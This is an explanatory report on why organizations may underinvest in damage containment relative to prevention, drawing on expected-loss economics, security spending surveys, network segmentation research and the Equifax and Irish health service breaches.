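# Why organizations underinvest in damage containment relative to prevention

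## What containment is and how to tell whether it is underfunded

Damage containment is the part of risk management that limits how much harm a failure does once it happens. People in fields as different as computer security, forestry, banking and nuclear power often complain that organizations neglect it, because they spend money to make failures less likely but have little in place for when one occurs. This complaint is hard to check because people use the same words for different things, and because a small containment budget may be appropriate.

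Fire safety in a house shows how prevention, detection, containment and response differ. Banning smoking in the kitchen is prevention because it makes a fire there less likely. A smoke alarm is detection because it doesn't stop a fire from starting but warns the family while there is still time to act. A fire door between the kitchen and the hall is containment because it holds back flames and smoke for a while, whatever started the fire. The fire brigade is response because it comes once something is burning.

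Even a plain bedroom door, when closed, keeps out much of the heat and carbon monoxide from a house fire. In the tests behind the Fire Safety Research Institute's *Close Before You Doze* (2021), rooms with the door closed averaged less than 100 degrees Fahrenheit, while rooms with the door open passed 1,000. Carbon monoxide was about 100 parts per million behind the closed door and 10,000 in the open room. Closing the door costs nothing, so a household can have useful containment without a containment budget.

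Prevention makes a failure less likely. Detection reveals a failure or an attack, before or while it does harm. Containment consists of measures an organization puts in place before a failure to limit the resulting harm, including the tested ability to restore what the failure destroys. Response is the work people do once a failure has begun, such as firefighting or expelling an intruder.

Backups count as containment on this definition. A company makes them before an attack or disk failure, and they reduce the harm by letting it rebuild its records, though they don't make either event less likely. The rebuilding itself is response. Testing matters too, because a company that has never tried to restore its systems from its backups does not know whether they work.

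Other schemes divide the work differently. NIST, the US standards agency, puts backups under "Protect" in its Cybersecurity Framework 2.0 (2024), alongside login controls and staff training, and puts incident containment under "Respond". Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues (2025), in *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management*, write that the protective work prevents some incidents and reduces the impact of others. A security budget that follows NIST's headings therefore doesn't show what share goes to containment. Some individual measures also serve both purposes. Courbage, Rey and Treich, in *Prevention and precaution*, a survey of the economics, give the example of good brakes, which make a collision less likely and less severe.

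### Expected loss and the equal-returns test

Expected loss is the probability of a failure (p) multiplied by the harm it would cause (L). A company with a 10% chance each year of a failure that would cost it $10 million has an expected loss of $1 million a year, which is the average loss over many years or across many such companies. Prevention reduces p, and containment reduces L. Economists, following Isaac Ehrlich and Gary Becker, call prevention self-protection and containment self-insurance.

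Either halving the probability to 5% or halving the harm to $5 million cuts the expected loss to $500,000. Each measure alone is therefore worth up to $500,000 a year to the company. Doing both leaves a 5% chance of losing $5 million, an expected loss of $250,000, so together they save $750,000. The second measure, whichever it is, adds only $250,000 because the first has already halved the expected loss.

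Which measures are worth buying then depends on their prices. Suppose that halving the probability costs $300,000 a year and halving the harm costs $20,000. Prevention by itself saves $500,000 a year, which is more than it costs. If containment is already in place, prevention saves only $250,000, which is less than it costs. The company does best with containment alone, which leaves it $480,000 a year ahead, compared with $430,000 with both and $200,000 with prevention alone.

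If the price of prevention dropped to $200,000, both measures would be worth having. The company would then spend ten times as much on prevention as on containment without neglecting either, so unequal budgets alone don't show that containment is underfunded.

Most real spending comes in smaller steps, and each further step usually buys less. Write x for a year's spending on prevention and y for a year's spending on containment, with p(x) and L(y) both falling, more and more slowly, as spending rises. The company's total yearly cost is

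x + y + p(x) × L(y)

and, if both kinds of measure are worth buying at all, it is lowest where one more dollar on either side removes exactly one dollar of expected loss:

−p′(x) × L(y) = 1 and −p(x) × L′(y) = 1

Here p′ and L′ are the rates at which probability and harm change with spending. A company with a fixed budget may run out of money before it reaches that point, but the two left-hand sides should still be equal. If they differ, the company can lower its expected loss without spending more by moving money to whichever of prevention or containment removes more expected loss per dollar.

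Containment is underfunded relative to prevention if the last dollar spent on it reduces expected loss by more than the last dollar spent on prevention. When the two reductions are equal, the balance is right, but the company may still be spending too little on both. If even the first dollar spent on containment would reduce expected loss by less than the last dollar spent on prevention, the right containment budget is zero. Some measures, such as a fire door, can't be bought a dollar at a time. For these, a company has to make a cruder comparison between the measure's full price and how much it would reduce expected loss, given the measures already in place.

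Expected loss also leaves out fear of ruin. A company that a $10 million loss would bankrupt has reason to pay more for protection than its expected loss alone would justify. In the standard models that Courbage and colleagues survey, greater risk aversion always raises spending on reducing the size of a loss, but does not always raise spending on reducing its probability. A cautious organization should therefore lean towards containment. But this result fails when the buyer can't be sure the measure will work, and containment measures get their real test only when a loss occurs. A company that doubts its backups will work, for example, may reasonably spend less on them.

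Whether an organization underinvests depends partly on whose harm L includes. Underinvestment means spending less on a measure than its benefits justify, and those benefits can be judged by the organization's own interest or by society's. Suppose the same failure costs the company $10 million and its customers and neighbours another $30 million. Halving all of that harm saves the company $500,000 a year and saves society, including the company, $2 million a year. If the measure costs $1 million a year, refusing it is in the company's interest but leaves society worse off. The Council of Economic Advisers' *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018) makes this point about computer security, where harm to outsiders may lead firms to "rational underinvestment" compared with the social optimum. Liability limits, which cap what an organization must pay for harm, can widen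 the gap between the company's interest and society's.

In this example, though, prevention has the same gap, since halving the probability would also save the company $500,000 and everyone together $2 million. Harm to outsiders can explain low spending on safety in general, but it doesn't explain why companies would favor prevention over containment.

### When the probability is wrong

All these calculations assume that p is known. Containment is worth more than they show, mainly because it still helps when somebody has underestimated p or never imagined the failure. Suppose the company's 10% estimate covered only the causes it had thought of, and the true figure is 30%. Its prevention measure halves the 10% from those causes but doesn't affect the other 20%, so p falls from 30% to 25%. Its containment measure halves the harm whatever the cause.

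| Measures in place | Expected loss if p is 10% | Expected loss if p is really 30% |
|---|---|---|
| None | $1 million | $3 million |
| Prevention, halving the known causes | $0.5 million | $2.5 million |
| Containment, halving the harm | $0.5 million | $1.5 million |
| Both | $0.25 million | $1.25 million |

Prevention by itself still saves $500,000 a year, while containment now saves $1.5 million. Containment's advantage depends on the missing 20% coming from causes the company did not foresee. If the company had instead misjudged how often a known cause strikes, halving that cause would also save $1.5 million. Containment also has to work against the unforeseen failure; a fire door, for example, does not limit flood damage. The argument favors prevention when the mistake is in L, because a company that has overlooked a kind of harm its containment does not limit will get more out of prevention.

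Estimates of p can be too low. After the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman found, in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, that working engineers put the chance of losing a vehicle at roughly 1 in 100, while management put it near 1 in 100,000. At management's figure, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one. Cross and Vesely report in *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data* that new rockets have failed significantly more often in their early flights than formal risk assessments predicted. Those assessments typically describe a mature vehicle, after testing and flight have eliminated its early faults.

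Rockets are a hard case, and they are poor evidence that an ordinary company's guess of 10% is too low. If the true figure were 3%, containment would save only $150,000 a year. For very small probabilities, however, there is a general argument that the error runs mostly one way. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that an expert's figure is the probability of the catastrophe given that the expert's argument is sound. Writing X for the catastrophe and A for the soundness of the argument, the probability that matters is

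P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

In their example, a report gives the chance of disaster as one in a billion. Suppose there is a one in a thousand chance that the report contains a serious flaw, and a one in a thousand chance of disaster if it does. The chance of disaster is then about one in a million, a thousand times the report's estimate. The same correction would barely change an estimate of 10%. The possibility of a flawed report therefore adds most to the case for containment where experts call a very harmful failure practically impossible, and adds almost nothing for routine breakdowns.

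### Anticipation and resilience

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky built a theory of safety around this kind of uncertainty. In *Trial Without Error*, a letter to *American Scientist* days after the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, Wildavsky (1979) described two ways of coping with risk. Anticipation means trying to foresee and prevent harm. Resilience is the capacity to overcome unexpected difficulties after they occur. He thought the two had to be balanced, because people could overdo either. A society that relied only on resilience would overload its capacity to respond. A society that tried to guard against every conceivable harm would use up the resources it needed for responding and concentrate its risks in a few large organizations. It would have fewer accidents, but an unexpected one would be more likely to become a catastrophe. He preferred to guard against only the most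 likely or most dangerous harms and deal with the rest as they came.

Anticipation works when people know what the harm will be, how probable it is and what remedy exists, according to Wildavsky and Wildavsky's *Risk and Safety*. Resilience needs less foresight and more general resources, such as wealth, knowledge and organizational capacity, that people can apply to unexpected problems. Martin Katzman, reviewing Wildavsky's 1988 book *Searching for Safety*, drew the rule that anticipation suits familiar technologies whose failures are not catastrophic, while a general capacity to recover may be better for unfamiliar ones. However, Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) accepted in *The Prophylactic Presidency* that a society would have to anticipate harm that would leave nobody able to recover.

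By the time he wrote *Searching for Safety*, Wildavsky held that resilience is usually the better strategy. That judgement is about whole societies and their regulators, and it has little support. Boin, Comfort and Demchak (2010), in *The Rise of Resilience*, note that the book earned much praise but inspired little empirical work. They add that resilience may have severe drawbacks.

Containment is also narrower than Wildavsky's resilience because it requires some foresight. Someone has to foresee fire to fit a fire door, even if nobody foresees what will start it. Boin and colleagues describe a range from preventing something bad to recovering from it, with keeping it from getting worse somewhere in the middle. The fire door belongs in the middle, and tested backups are nearer the recovery end. Wildavsky's warning about balance applies to both, because a company that relied on its backups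 and let every attack through would spend its time restoring files.

### Evidence that could show underinvestment

Accounts almost never record what the last dollar spent on prevention or on containment achieved, so the evidence has to be indirect. Three kinds can be useful: containment measures with good returns that organizations don't buy, statements of motive, and measures that organizations adopt quickly after a disaster even though neither the cost nor the technology has changed.

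The most direct evidence of underfunding is a containment measure that the organization didn't buy, if someone can show that it would have saved more than it cost, given the existing prevention. Showing this requires believable figures for p, L and the measure's full cost. The full cost includes the inconvenience to staff who work around the measure every day, which rarely appears on an invoice.

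Minutes, testimony and survey answers can show why people rejected a measure, though explanations given after an accident are less trustworthy than those written before it. If a manager wrote that containment was unnecessary because the accident could not happen, others can check that estimate of p, the probability of an accident. If the manager instead wrote that the measure would cost more than the harm it would avert, that calculation may be right.

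When a whole industry adopts a measure within months of a disaster, and could have bought it on the same terms the year before, the earlier refusal may have been neglect. But people may also have learned something about p or L from the disaster that no reasonable person had known, or public anger may have pushed firms into spending more on the measure than it was worth. Official inquiries do not always separate these explanations. Boin and colleagues note that a committee that starts from a disaster easily comes to see it as the inevitable result of faults inside the system, and then has trouble judging whether the organization could have prevented it.

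## What surveys show about security spending

Most figures on how organizations divide money between prevention and containment come from computer security. One widely quoted set seems to refute the claim that organizations neglect containment. In Ponemon Institute's *The Economic Value of Prevention in the Cybersecurity Lifecycle* (2020), a survey of 634 IT and security staff, prevention received only 21% of the average security budget. The other 79% went to detection, containment, recovery and remediation.

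### How the split depends on the grouping

The Ponemon Institute, a research firm, asked respondents to divide 100 points among five phases to show how their organizations spent their security money. On average, they gave containment 29 points, detection 26, prevention 21, recovery 14 and remediation 10.

The phases had unusual definitions. Prevention meant stopping malicious software before it ran, which leaves out a good deal of ordinary preventive work. Remediation meant making sure that the people, processes and technology were in place to prevent future attacks, so most people would call it prevention too. Moving that phase and detection to the other side of the line changes the result:

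| Phases counted on the prevention side | Prevention side | Remaining phases |
|---|---|---|
| Prevention | 21% | 79% |
| Prevention and detection | 47% | 53% |
| Prevention, detection and remediation | 57% | 43% |

Grouping detection with prevention seems reasonable, since the respondents did not separate them. When Ponemon Institute asked what they used to prevent attacks, the most common answer, at 44%, was endpoint detection and response, software that watches laptops and servers for signs of an attack. 31% named isolation, which sounds more like containment.

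The remaining 43% consists largely of spending on response, rather than on containment measures put in place before a failure. Ponemon Institute's containment phase begins once somebody has identified a threat, and its recovery phase comes after that. A company that had divided its network into zones years earlier would have had no obvious phase to put the cost under. The share spent on containment measures like this could be well below 43%, and the survey doesn't show whether it is larger or smaller than the share for prevention.

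The respondents' statements about motive are better evidence against the claim. Seventy-six percent agreed that their organization focused on detection because prevention seemed too difficult, and 65% agreed that it believed preventing attacks was impossible. These employees described employers that had lost faith in prevention, the reverse of the usual complaint. However, the respondents were a small, self-selected group. Ponemon Institute approached 16,771 people and got usable answers from 3.8% of them. A third of those who answered were technicians, who may never have seen their organization's budget.

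### Surveys paid for by sellers

*Cybersecurity prevention can save your company $682K* (Bernard, 2020) notes that Deep Instinct, which paid for the survey, sells software that uses neural networks to prevent attacks. The company therefore had an interest in showing that organizations spend too little on prevention. A seller of backup or network segmentation products would have had the opposite interest, and could have written a different headline from the same answers by counting detection and remediation as prevention.

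Some later reports also overstated the survey's figures. Deep Instinct (2020) wrote that almost 80% of budgets went to "non-prevention priorities", which is accurate under the survey's definitions. The notes to CyberWire-X's *The cybersecurity paradox*, a podcast with Deep Instinct's head of product marketing as a guest, said that 80% went to detection and containment alone, but those two phases add up to 55% in the survey. Security Magazine's *Preventing Cyberattack Penetration Can Save Enterprises $1.4 Million Per Incident* (2020) reported that only 24% of security professionals focus on prevention. That figure seems to be everyone who did not agree with the statement about focusing on detection, which would include people who were unsure.

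More seriously, Ponemon Institute used the wrong percentage to calculate its headline saving of $682,650 from preventing a phishing attack, in which a fraudulent message tricks somebody into letting the attacker in. It started from an average cost of $832,500 per attack, took 18% of that as the cost of prevention, and counted the other 82% as the saving. But the appendix gives 18% as the share of respondents who had dealt with their phishing attack at the prevention stage, not as a share of the cost. Ponemon Institute treated the percentages for the other four kinds of attack the same way. When it asked respondents directly what prevention would have saved them, the average answer for phishing was $201,250, less than a third of the published figure.

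Sponsorship doesn't make the 21% false, and Ponemon Institute published the detailed answers that make these checks possible. But the choice of definitions and headline numbers favored the sponsor's product. Other sellers' material has a similar slant. In a survey report from IBM, which sells automation tools, 76% of respondents rated automation as very valuable to their security, compared with 62% for "cyber resilience". These ratings don't contradict the Ponemon split, because they measure value rather than spending and IBM's definition of resilience includes prevention. Sophos' *Explore how prevention-first security improves your IT team's ROI* cites an average ransomware recovery cost of $1.5 million as a reason to buy prevention, though a backup company could use the same figure to sell backups.

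Newer surveys from organizations with less to sell cannot replace the Ponemon split because they divide budgets differently. IANS Research's *CISOs face tough challenges as budgets tighten* (2025), based on answers from 628 security chiefs, put software at about 30% of the average security budget, second only to staff. Salaries can't be sorted into prevention and containment without knowing how employees spend their time, since the same engineer may install updates and test backups. If anything, the security chiefs' stated priorities lean away from prevention. IANS Research's *What are the Top Security Budget Spend Priorities?* (2025) lists operational resilience, regulatory compliance and better response.

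*NIS Investments 2025* (Philippou, Komzaite-Kraujale and Skritaite, 2025), a report for the European Union's cybersecurity agency, surveyed 1,080 professionals, mostly at large organizations in critical sectors such as energy and health. Security took 9% of IT budgets, and 70% of respondents named regulation as a main reason for the spending. If the law largely determines what organizations buy, their budgets partly reflect legislators' priorities. Asked which requirements of NIS2, the EU's main cybersecurity law, were hardest, half of respondents chose fixing known software flaws, which is prevention, and 49% chose business continuity and disaster recovery, which is mostly containment. This suggests that organizations find prevention and containment about equally hard.

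### What British businesses have in place

Without a reliable budget split between prevention and containment, the next best evidence is which security measures organizations have. The strongest survey of these measures is the *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), which the research company Ipsos carried out for the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) and the Home Office. Between August and December 2025, Ipsos questioned a random sample of 2,112 businesses, mostly by telephone, and weighted the answers to match the country's businesses by size, sector and region. The sample excluded sole traders and businesses with no IT or online presence. The margin of error for all businesses is between 1.6 and 2.6 percentage points.

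The results below are given for all businesses and separately for those with at least 250 employees. A continuity plan sets out how a business will keep working during a disruption. Continuity plans and incident response plans both count as containment because businesses make them beforehand, even though carrying them out is response.

| Measure | Kind | All businesses | Large businesses |
|---|---|---|---|
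| Up-to-date malware protection | Prevention | 81% | 93% |
| Two-factor login | Prevention | 47% | 90% |
| Policy of installing security updates within 14 days | Prevention | 34% | 73% |
| Staff training or awareness sessions in the past year | Prevention | 19% | 84% |
| Backup of any kind | Containment | 88% (cloud backup: 74%) | 90% |
| Separate Wi-Fi for staff and visitors | Containment | 38% | 85% |
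| Continuity plan covering cyber security | Containment | 33% | 85% |
| Formal incident response plan | Containment | 25% | 76% |

Some containment measures are more common than some preventive ones. More businesses make backups than have malware protection, and more have a response plan than train their staff. Restricting administrator rights, which 73% of businesses do, also limits harm, because an intruder who takes over an ordinary employee's account can't change the whole system. Comparing only malware protection with the last three rows would suggest that businesses neglect containment, since malware protection is 56 points more common than a response plan.

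The measures that most businesses have tend to run by themselves once set up. Malware protection comes with Windows, and many cloud services copy files automatically. Plans, training and prompt updates take repeated work and are much less common, whether they prevent failures or contain them. The European figures suggest the same about updates, since Philippou and colleagues found that 28% of organizations took more than three months to fix critical flaws in critical systems. Effort seems to explain the British pattern better than a preference for prevention does, although eight measures are too few to prove it.

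The gaps also vary greatly with business size. Among large businesses, the gap between malware protection and a response plan is 17 points, compared with 56 among all businesses, and the gap between malware protection and separate Wi-Fi is 8 points, compared with 43. The figures for large businesses are less precise because they come from only 155 firms, but these differences are too big to be chance. The figures for all businesses mostly describe very small ones. DSIT notes that firms with fewer than ten employees make up 81% of UK businesses, not counting sole traders.

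Having no formal plan may be sensible for many of those small firms, because a firm of five people could easily spend more on writing and rehearsing a plan than the plan would save. In the survey, 43% of businesses had noticed a breach or attack in the previous year. Their median estimate of the cost of the most disruptive one was £0, and nearly three quarters said recovery had taken no time. Only one in twenty of the affected businesses, or about 2% of all businesses, put the cost at £4,000 or more.

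That reasoning depends on expensive attacks being as rare as the survey suggests. DSIT warns that a survey of this size doesn't fully capture extreme costs, and that badly hit organizations may be less willing to take part. Containment is worth most in these severe attacks. The estimates also cover only the business's own costs, so they can't show whether its choice is good for the customers whose data it holds.

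### What businesses changed after a breach

A breach might lead a business to add containment if it showed that the business had too little. Of the 970 businesses that could identify their most disruptive breach, 61% had since done something to prevent another. The most common changes were to people or training (31%) and to technology, such as updated antivirus software (29%). Fewer (8%) changed their governance, for example by monitoring more, and 37% did nothing.

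Businesses that had lost something in the breach, such as money or files, did more in response. Of these 175 firms, 83% took some action and 14% took none. Technical changes were the most common, at 41%, compared with 33% for changes to people or training.

Most of the examples DSIT gives are prevention or detection, but these answers are weak evidence of a bias towards prevention. DSIT presents all the examples as steps to prevent further breaches, so a business that had only improved its backups might not have mentioned it. Also, half of the businesses that reported a breach or attack had experienced only phishing, and teaching staff to recognize fraudulent messages is a natural reaction to that.

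### From having a measure to being able to use it

A business counts the same in an adoption rate whether it spends £50 or £50,000 a year on a measure. The rate also doesn't show how useful the measure is to each business. A firm that never has visitors, for example, gains nothing from separate visitor Wi-Fi. Separate visitor Wi-Fi is also only a small part of network segmentation, since an intruder on the staff network may still be able to reach everything else.

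The British figures rule out the usual, general claim that organizations underinvest in containment relative to prevention. Nearly nine in ten businesses have backups, which are a form of containment. There is more support for the narrower complaint that containment might not work when needed. In 44 longer interviews that accompanied the survey, DSIT found that most organizations had some sort of incident response plan, but only a minority had tested theirs thoroughly. Someone at a large manufacturer said "This keeps me awake at night" about the company's plan, which was untested and partly unwritten.

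Exceptions included a large entertainment business that had rehearsed its plan by having staff talk through an imaginary ransomware attack, which prompted good questions from its IT department. A large transport company had turned down cyber insurance because it preferred to spend the money on recovering faster. Interviews like these can't show how common either attitude is. The 88% figure for backups also doesn't show how many businesses could rebuild their systems from backups, because it includes businesses that have never tried.

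## Network segmentation

Network segmentation means dividing a computer network into zones so that an intruder in one cannot freely reach the others. A simple example is separate visitor Wi-Fi, which 38% of British businesses have. Segmentation is a form of containment and does little to stop an intruder from getting into the first machine.

### How an intruder spreads

An attack often starts on a machine that holds nothing valuable, such as an office laptop whose user opened a fraudulent attachment. *Data Protection* (2018), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office, describes what usually follows. The attackers scan the network to map it and find where it may store interesting data. They use the first machine's access rights to get into other servers, and any passwords they find to get into more machines. Security specialists call this lateral movement. The attackers favor ordinary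 administration tools because these blend in with normal activity.

Segmentation puts firewalls or similar controls inside a company's network to allow some connections and block others. A firewall that stands only between the company and the internet can't stop lateral movement. With segmentation, office laptops might be able to reach the company's internal website but not its payroll database.

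An intruder can still move freely within a large zone. Microsegmentation sets rules for much smaller groups, down to a single workload (an application or service running on a server). *Microsegmentation in Zero Trust, Part One* (2025), guidance from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, gives the example of a data center whose servers all share one zone, so any compromised machine in the organization may be able to reach all of them. Under microsegmentation, each server can communicate only with the servers it needs for its work. More advanced systems also check who is connecting and from where, so an employee connecting at night from an unknown device abroad might have less access.

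Suppose a company has 1,000 machines on an undivided network. An intruder on one machine can try to connect to the other 999. If the company divides the network into 20 zones of 50 machines and blocks all traffic between zones, the intruder can reach only the other 49 machines in the same zone. But few companies could work with all that traffic blocked, so somebody has to decide what each zone may send to every other zone. Each direction needs its own decision, because letting laptops open connections to a database is different from letting the database open connections to laptops. Twenty zones therefore require 20 × 19 = 380 decisions.

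| Equal zones | Other machines within reach if zones are sealed | Directed pairs of zones |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 999 | 0 |
| 5 | 199 | 20 |
| 20 | 49 | 380 |
| 100 | 9 | 9,900 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 999,000 |

The first few zones provide most of the protection. Dividing the network into five zones puts 800 machines out of reach and requires 20 decisions, while going from 20 zones to 100 protects only 40 more machines and adds 9,520 decisions. Administrators can reduce the work by blocking everything by default and writing rules only for the traffic the business needs, but they still have to find out what that traffic is and update the rules when it changes.

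These figures assume that the zones are sealed off from one another. If every zone can connect to a shared file server, and that server can connect back to every zone, an intruder who takes over the server can reach the whole network in two steps. The number of machines is also a poor measure of harm, because one zone around the customer database could be worth more than the other 19 together.

### How many organizations have it

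The main surveys of segmentation adoption come from companies that sell it. For *The Segmentation Report* (2025), the network equipment maker Cisco hired the research firm Vanson Bourne to survey 1,000 people in eight countries who knew about segmentation and worked at organizations with at least 1,000 employees. Of these respondents, 79% called segmentation a top priority, but only 33% said their organization had fully implemented both large zones and microsegmentation.

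Akamai, which sells microsegmentation software, hired Phronesis Partners to survey 1,200 security and technology leaders. In the resulting *Segmentation Impact Study* (2025), 92% of organizations had basic network segmentation and 35% had microsegmentation. Another seller, Elisity, commissioned Omdia to survey 352 security leaders at US health and manufacturing organizations. In *90% of Organizations Are Falling Behind on Microsegmentation* (2026), 99% were implementing or planning microsegmentation. Of the 334 that had already started, only 9% had covered more than about 80% of their critical systems.

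| What counts as having segmentation | Share | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Basic network segmentation | 92% | Akamai |
| Large zones, mostly or fully in place | 76% | Cisco |
| Microsegmentation, mostly or fully in place | 73% | Cisco |
| Microsegmentation in use | 35% | Akamai |
| Large zones and microsegmentation, both fully in place | 33% | Cisco |
| Microsegmentation on more than about 80% of critical systems | 9% of those that had started | Elisity |

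Cisco's figure for microsegmentation (73%) is about twice Akamai's (35%), probably in part because the two surveys counted different things as microsegmentation. Cisco defined it as fine-grained controls between workloads, applications or services. Akamai listed application, data and identity-based segmentation separately from microsegmentation, so a company with rules between its applications could count towards Cisco's figure but not Akamai's.

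There is no standard scale for how segmented a network is, so survey respondents have to judge for themselves what "fully implemented" means. *How segmented is my network?* (2026) reviews earlier attempts to measure segmentation and finds that several assess its effects on security instead of how divided the network is.

The surveys contradict the broad claim that large organizations don't buy containment, since nearly all of Akamai's respondents had some segmentation. Most lack full microsegmentation, the finest and most laborious kind. Stopping short of that may be the right choice, even though sellers present it as a gap, because the number of decisions an organization has to make grows quickly as segmentation gets finer.

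### Equifax, 2017

In 2017, attackers took personal data on at least 145.5 million people from Equifax, one of the three largest US credit reporting companies. GAO, relying largely on the company's own account, traced the breach to a website where people could dispute errors in their credit records. The site ran software with a flaw that a government team had publicized in March. Equifax circulated the warning, but the mailing list was out of date and the people responsible for updating the software never received it. A scan a week later missed the flaw. In May, attackers used the flaw to get in.

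The website was associated with three databases. The attackers found unencrypted usernames and passwords, which they used to get into another 48 databases unrelated to the site. They ran about 9,000 queries and removed the data in small amounts over about 76 days. Equifax didn't notice because an expired certificate had stopped its monitoring equipment from inspecting encrypted traffic.

The lack of separation therefore gave an intruder with access to three databases access to 51. A stolen password works only if the intruder's machine can connect to the database, so limiting the website to its own three databases would have made the passwords for the other 48 useless from there. That limit wouldn't necessarily have protected 48 of every 51 records, because databases differ in size and the dispute files also contained personal information.

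Equifax's prevention and detection were no better than its containment. Installing the update would have closed the attackers' way in. The House Oversight Committee's *Committee Releases Report Revealing New Information on Equifax Data Breach* (2018) calls the breach "entirely preventable"; it summarizes an investigation by the committee's Republican staff. According to a summary by the privacy group EPIC, a Senate inquiry found that Equifax had chosen "efficient business operations rather than security protocols". This suggests that Equifax underinvested in security generally rather than favoring prevention.

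Within about a year of the breach, Equifax told GAO that it had restricted traffic between its internal servers. It could presumably have done this earlier, which suggests neglect. But Equifax also introduced a new process for finding and fixing software flaws, so its response doesn't show that it had neglected containment more than prevention.

### Ireland's health service, 2021

The attack on Ireland's Health Service Executive (HSE) shows more directly how harm can spread between organizations on an undivided network. *Conti cyber attack on the HSE* (2021), a review that the HSE's board commissioned from the consulting firm PwC, traces the attack to 18 March 2021, when an employee opened a malicious spreadsheet on a workstation whose antivirus software had not been updated for more than a year. The attackers first broke into the HSE's servers on 7 May. Between 8 and 12 May they got into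 seven hospitals, and early on 14 May they ran ransomware, which encrypts files so that criminals can demand payment for the key.

PwC describes the national health network as "flat", meaning largely undivided, which made it easy for staff to reach the applications they needed. According to PwC's review, this design and administrator permissions that nobody had mapped let the attackers reach systems at many organizations.

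According to The Stack, a technology news site, the attack affected more than 80% of the HSE's IT, and 31 of its 54 acute hospitals cancelled services, including surgery and radiotherapy. The HSE caused part of the disruption itself when it switched off all its systems and disconnected the national network from the internet to stop the attack. If the network had had working internal boundaries, the HSE might have been able to isolate the infected parts and keep others running.

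*Financial impact of cyber security attack* (2022), by Ireland's Comptroller and Auditor General, reports that the HSE took 57 days to detect the attack, compared with an average of 207, and 130 days to restore service, compared with an average of 70. The HSE had failed to act on several earlier warnings and detected the attackers only once the ransomware revealed them, so the 57 days do not reflect good detection. The flat network slowed recovery, but so did weak backups and the lack of a list of which clinical systems to restore first.

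The HSE's risk register rated a cyber attack as likely, with a 75% probability, and its impact as "major". But PwC found that managers had not made fully clear to the board how serious the risk was, and that known weaknesses had persisted for years. Prevention was also weak. Updates were missing across the network, and the HSE had only about 15 full-time security staff for more than 70,000 devices.

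The organizations on the network also had a reason to spend less than was best for the health service as a whole. Many made their own IT decisions but shared the risk of an attack, and no common rules set a minimum standard for connecting. Six of the seven hospitals that the attackers entered before running the ransomware were voluntary hospitals, which are separate legal entities. If one hospital had paid to separate itself, it would also have protected its neighbors, but it would have borne the whole cost. The same is true of much preventive work, so this doesn't explain why organizations would favor prevention over containment.

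### Why projects stall

Many organizations try to segment their networks but give up or stop partway. Cisco's *The Segmentation Report 2026* (2026) covers 400 failed projects at US companies with at least 500 employees, each project described by one practitioner. *Why network segmentation projects fail* (Dube, 2026) gives the detailed results. The practitioners scored 12 possible causes from 1 to 5 by how strongly they agreed that each had contributed to the failure.

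Fear of outages had the highest average score, at 4.2, but the other 11 causes averaged between 3.8 and 4.1, so the ranking is not very informative. Half of the respondents blamed nearly every cause, from unclear goals to poor tools, and another third reported many kinds of milder trouble. Only about one in twelve projects failed mainly because the rules took too much work to maintain, with fear of outages adding to the problem.

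Dube studied only failures, so these results can't show how often segmentation projects fail or whether successful ones run into the same difficulties. His definition of failure also included projects that were at least 20% late or over budget, some of which may have ended with a properly divided network. Dube works for Cisco, which commissioned the survey.

Still, several obstacles appear across the surveys. Companies often don't know which of their systems communicate with each other. In Cisco's 2025 survey, 32% of respondents named identifying legitimate traffic as a leading challenge, and 53% struggled to keep their rules up to date as networks and applications changed. An old program may contact another server only once a year, perhaps to close the accounts, and nobody will remember the connection until a new rule blocks it. To reduce this risk, CISA suggests dividing one application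 or area at a time and first running the rules in a mode that only reports violations, though this will miss any connection that isn't used during the test.

The knowledge needed to write the rules is also spread across several departments. Organizations in Cisco's 2025 survey used an average of three teams for segmentation, usually including network, security and software operations staff. Akamai found that security teams wanted segmentation projects and infrastructure teams supported them, but often nobody felt fully accountable for them. Business units worried that segmentation would slow or stop their applications.

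In hospitals, an outage can interrupt treatment. Health-system leaders in Elisity's *HIMSS Survey* ranked avoiding clinical downtime as their top priority for microsegmentation, and 40% said fear of disruption was blocking adoption.

Forrester (2026), a research firm that evaluates microsegmentation products, repeats a joke from vendors and security leaders that starting a microsegmentation project is a great way to get fired. The joke makes sense if managers judge staff by visible mistakes. Everyone notices when a new segmentation rule stops the order system, and the person who wrote it is easy to find. If the rule later keeps an intruder within one zone, hardly anyone may know. An employee can therefore have good reason to avoid a project that would benefit the company. Preventive work can also cause outages, such as when an update breaks an application, but segmentation is more likely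 to cause them because its purpose is to block connections.

### Whether low adoption is sensible

Companies may avoid microsegmentation because it costs more than it saves. For the company in the first section's example, halving the harm was worth $500,000 a year by itself, but only $250,000 once prevention had halved the probability. Suppose segmentation would halve the harm, cost $200,000 a year to run, and have a one in ten chance each year of causing a $1 million outage. Its expected cost is then $300,000 a year, so it is worth buying only if the company doesn't already have the prevention.

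Segmentation can become worth its cost if prevention becomes less effective. Forrester links new interest in microsegmentation to the emerging capabilities of the most advanced AI models, which have increased concern that companies can't fix software flaws quickly enough. In the example, if prevention stopped working, segmentation would again save $500,000 a year and be worth its cost.

Whether real companies resemble either case depends on how much segmentation reduces their losses, and the evidence from companies that sell it is weak. In Cisco's 2025 survey, organizations that had fully implemented both kinds of segmentation said they took an average of 20 days to contain and recover from their latest breach, compared with 29 for the rest. Akamai reports that users of microsegmentation contained ransomware 21.4% faster. Neither comparison shows that segmentation caused the difference. Akamai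 also found that organizations with a dedicated security operations center were more likely to use microsegmentation on their applications, and such a center could speed up containment on its own. The time saved also doesn't translate directly into money saved.

Akamai also found that 71% of organizations without microsegmentation were satisfied with their ability to limit the spread of attacks, compared with 81% of those that had it. If the satisfied organizations without it are right, many of them would gain little from adopting it. But they could be overconfident, because few organizations can know how well their boundaries work until somebody tests them.

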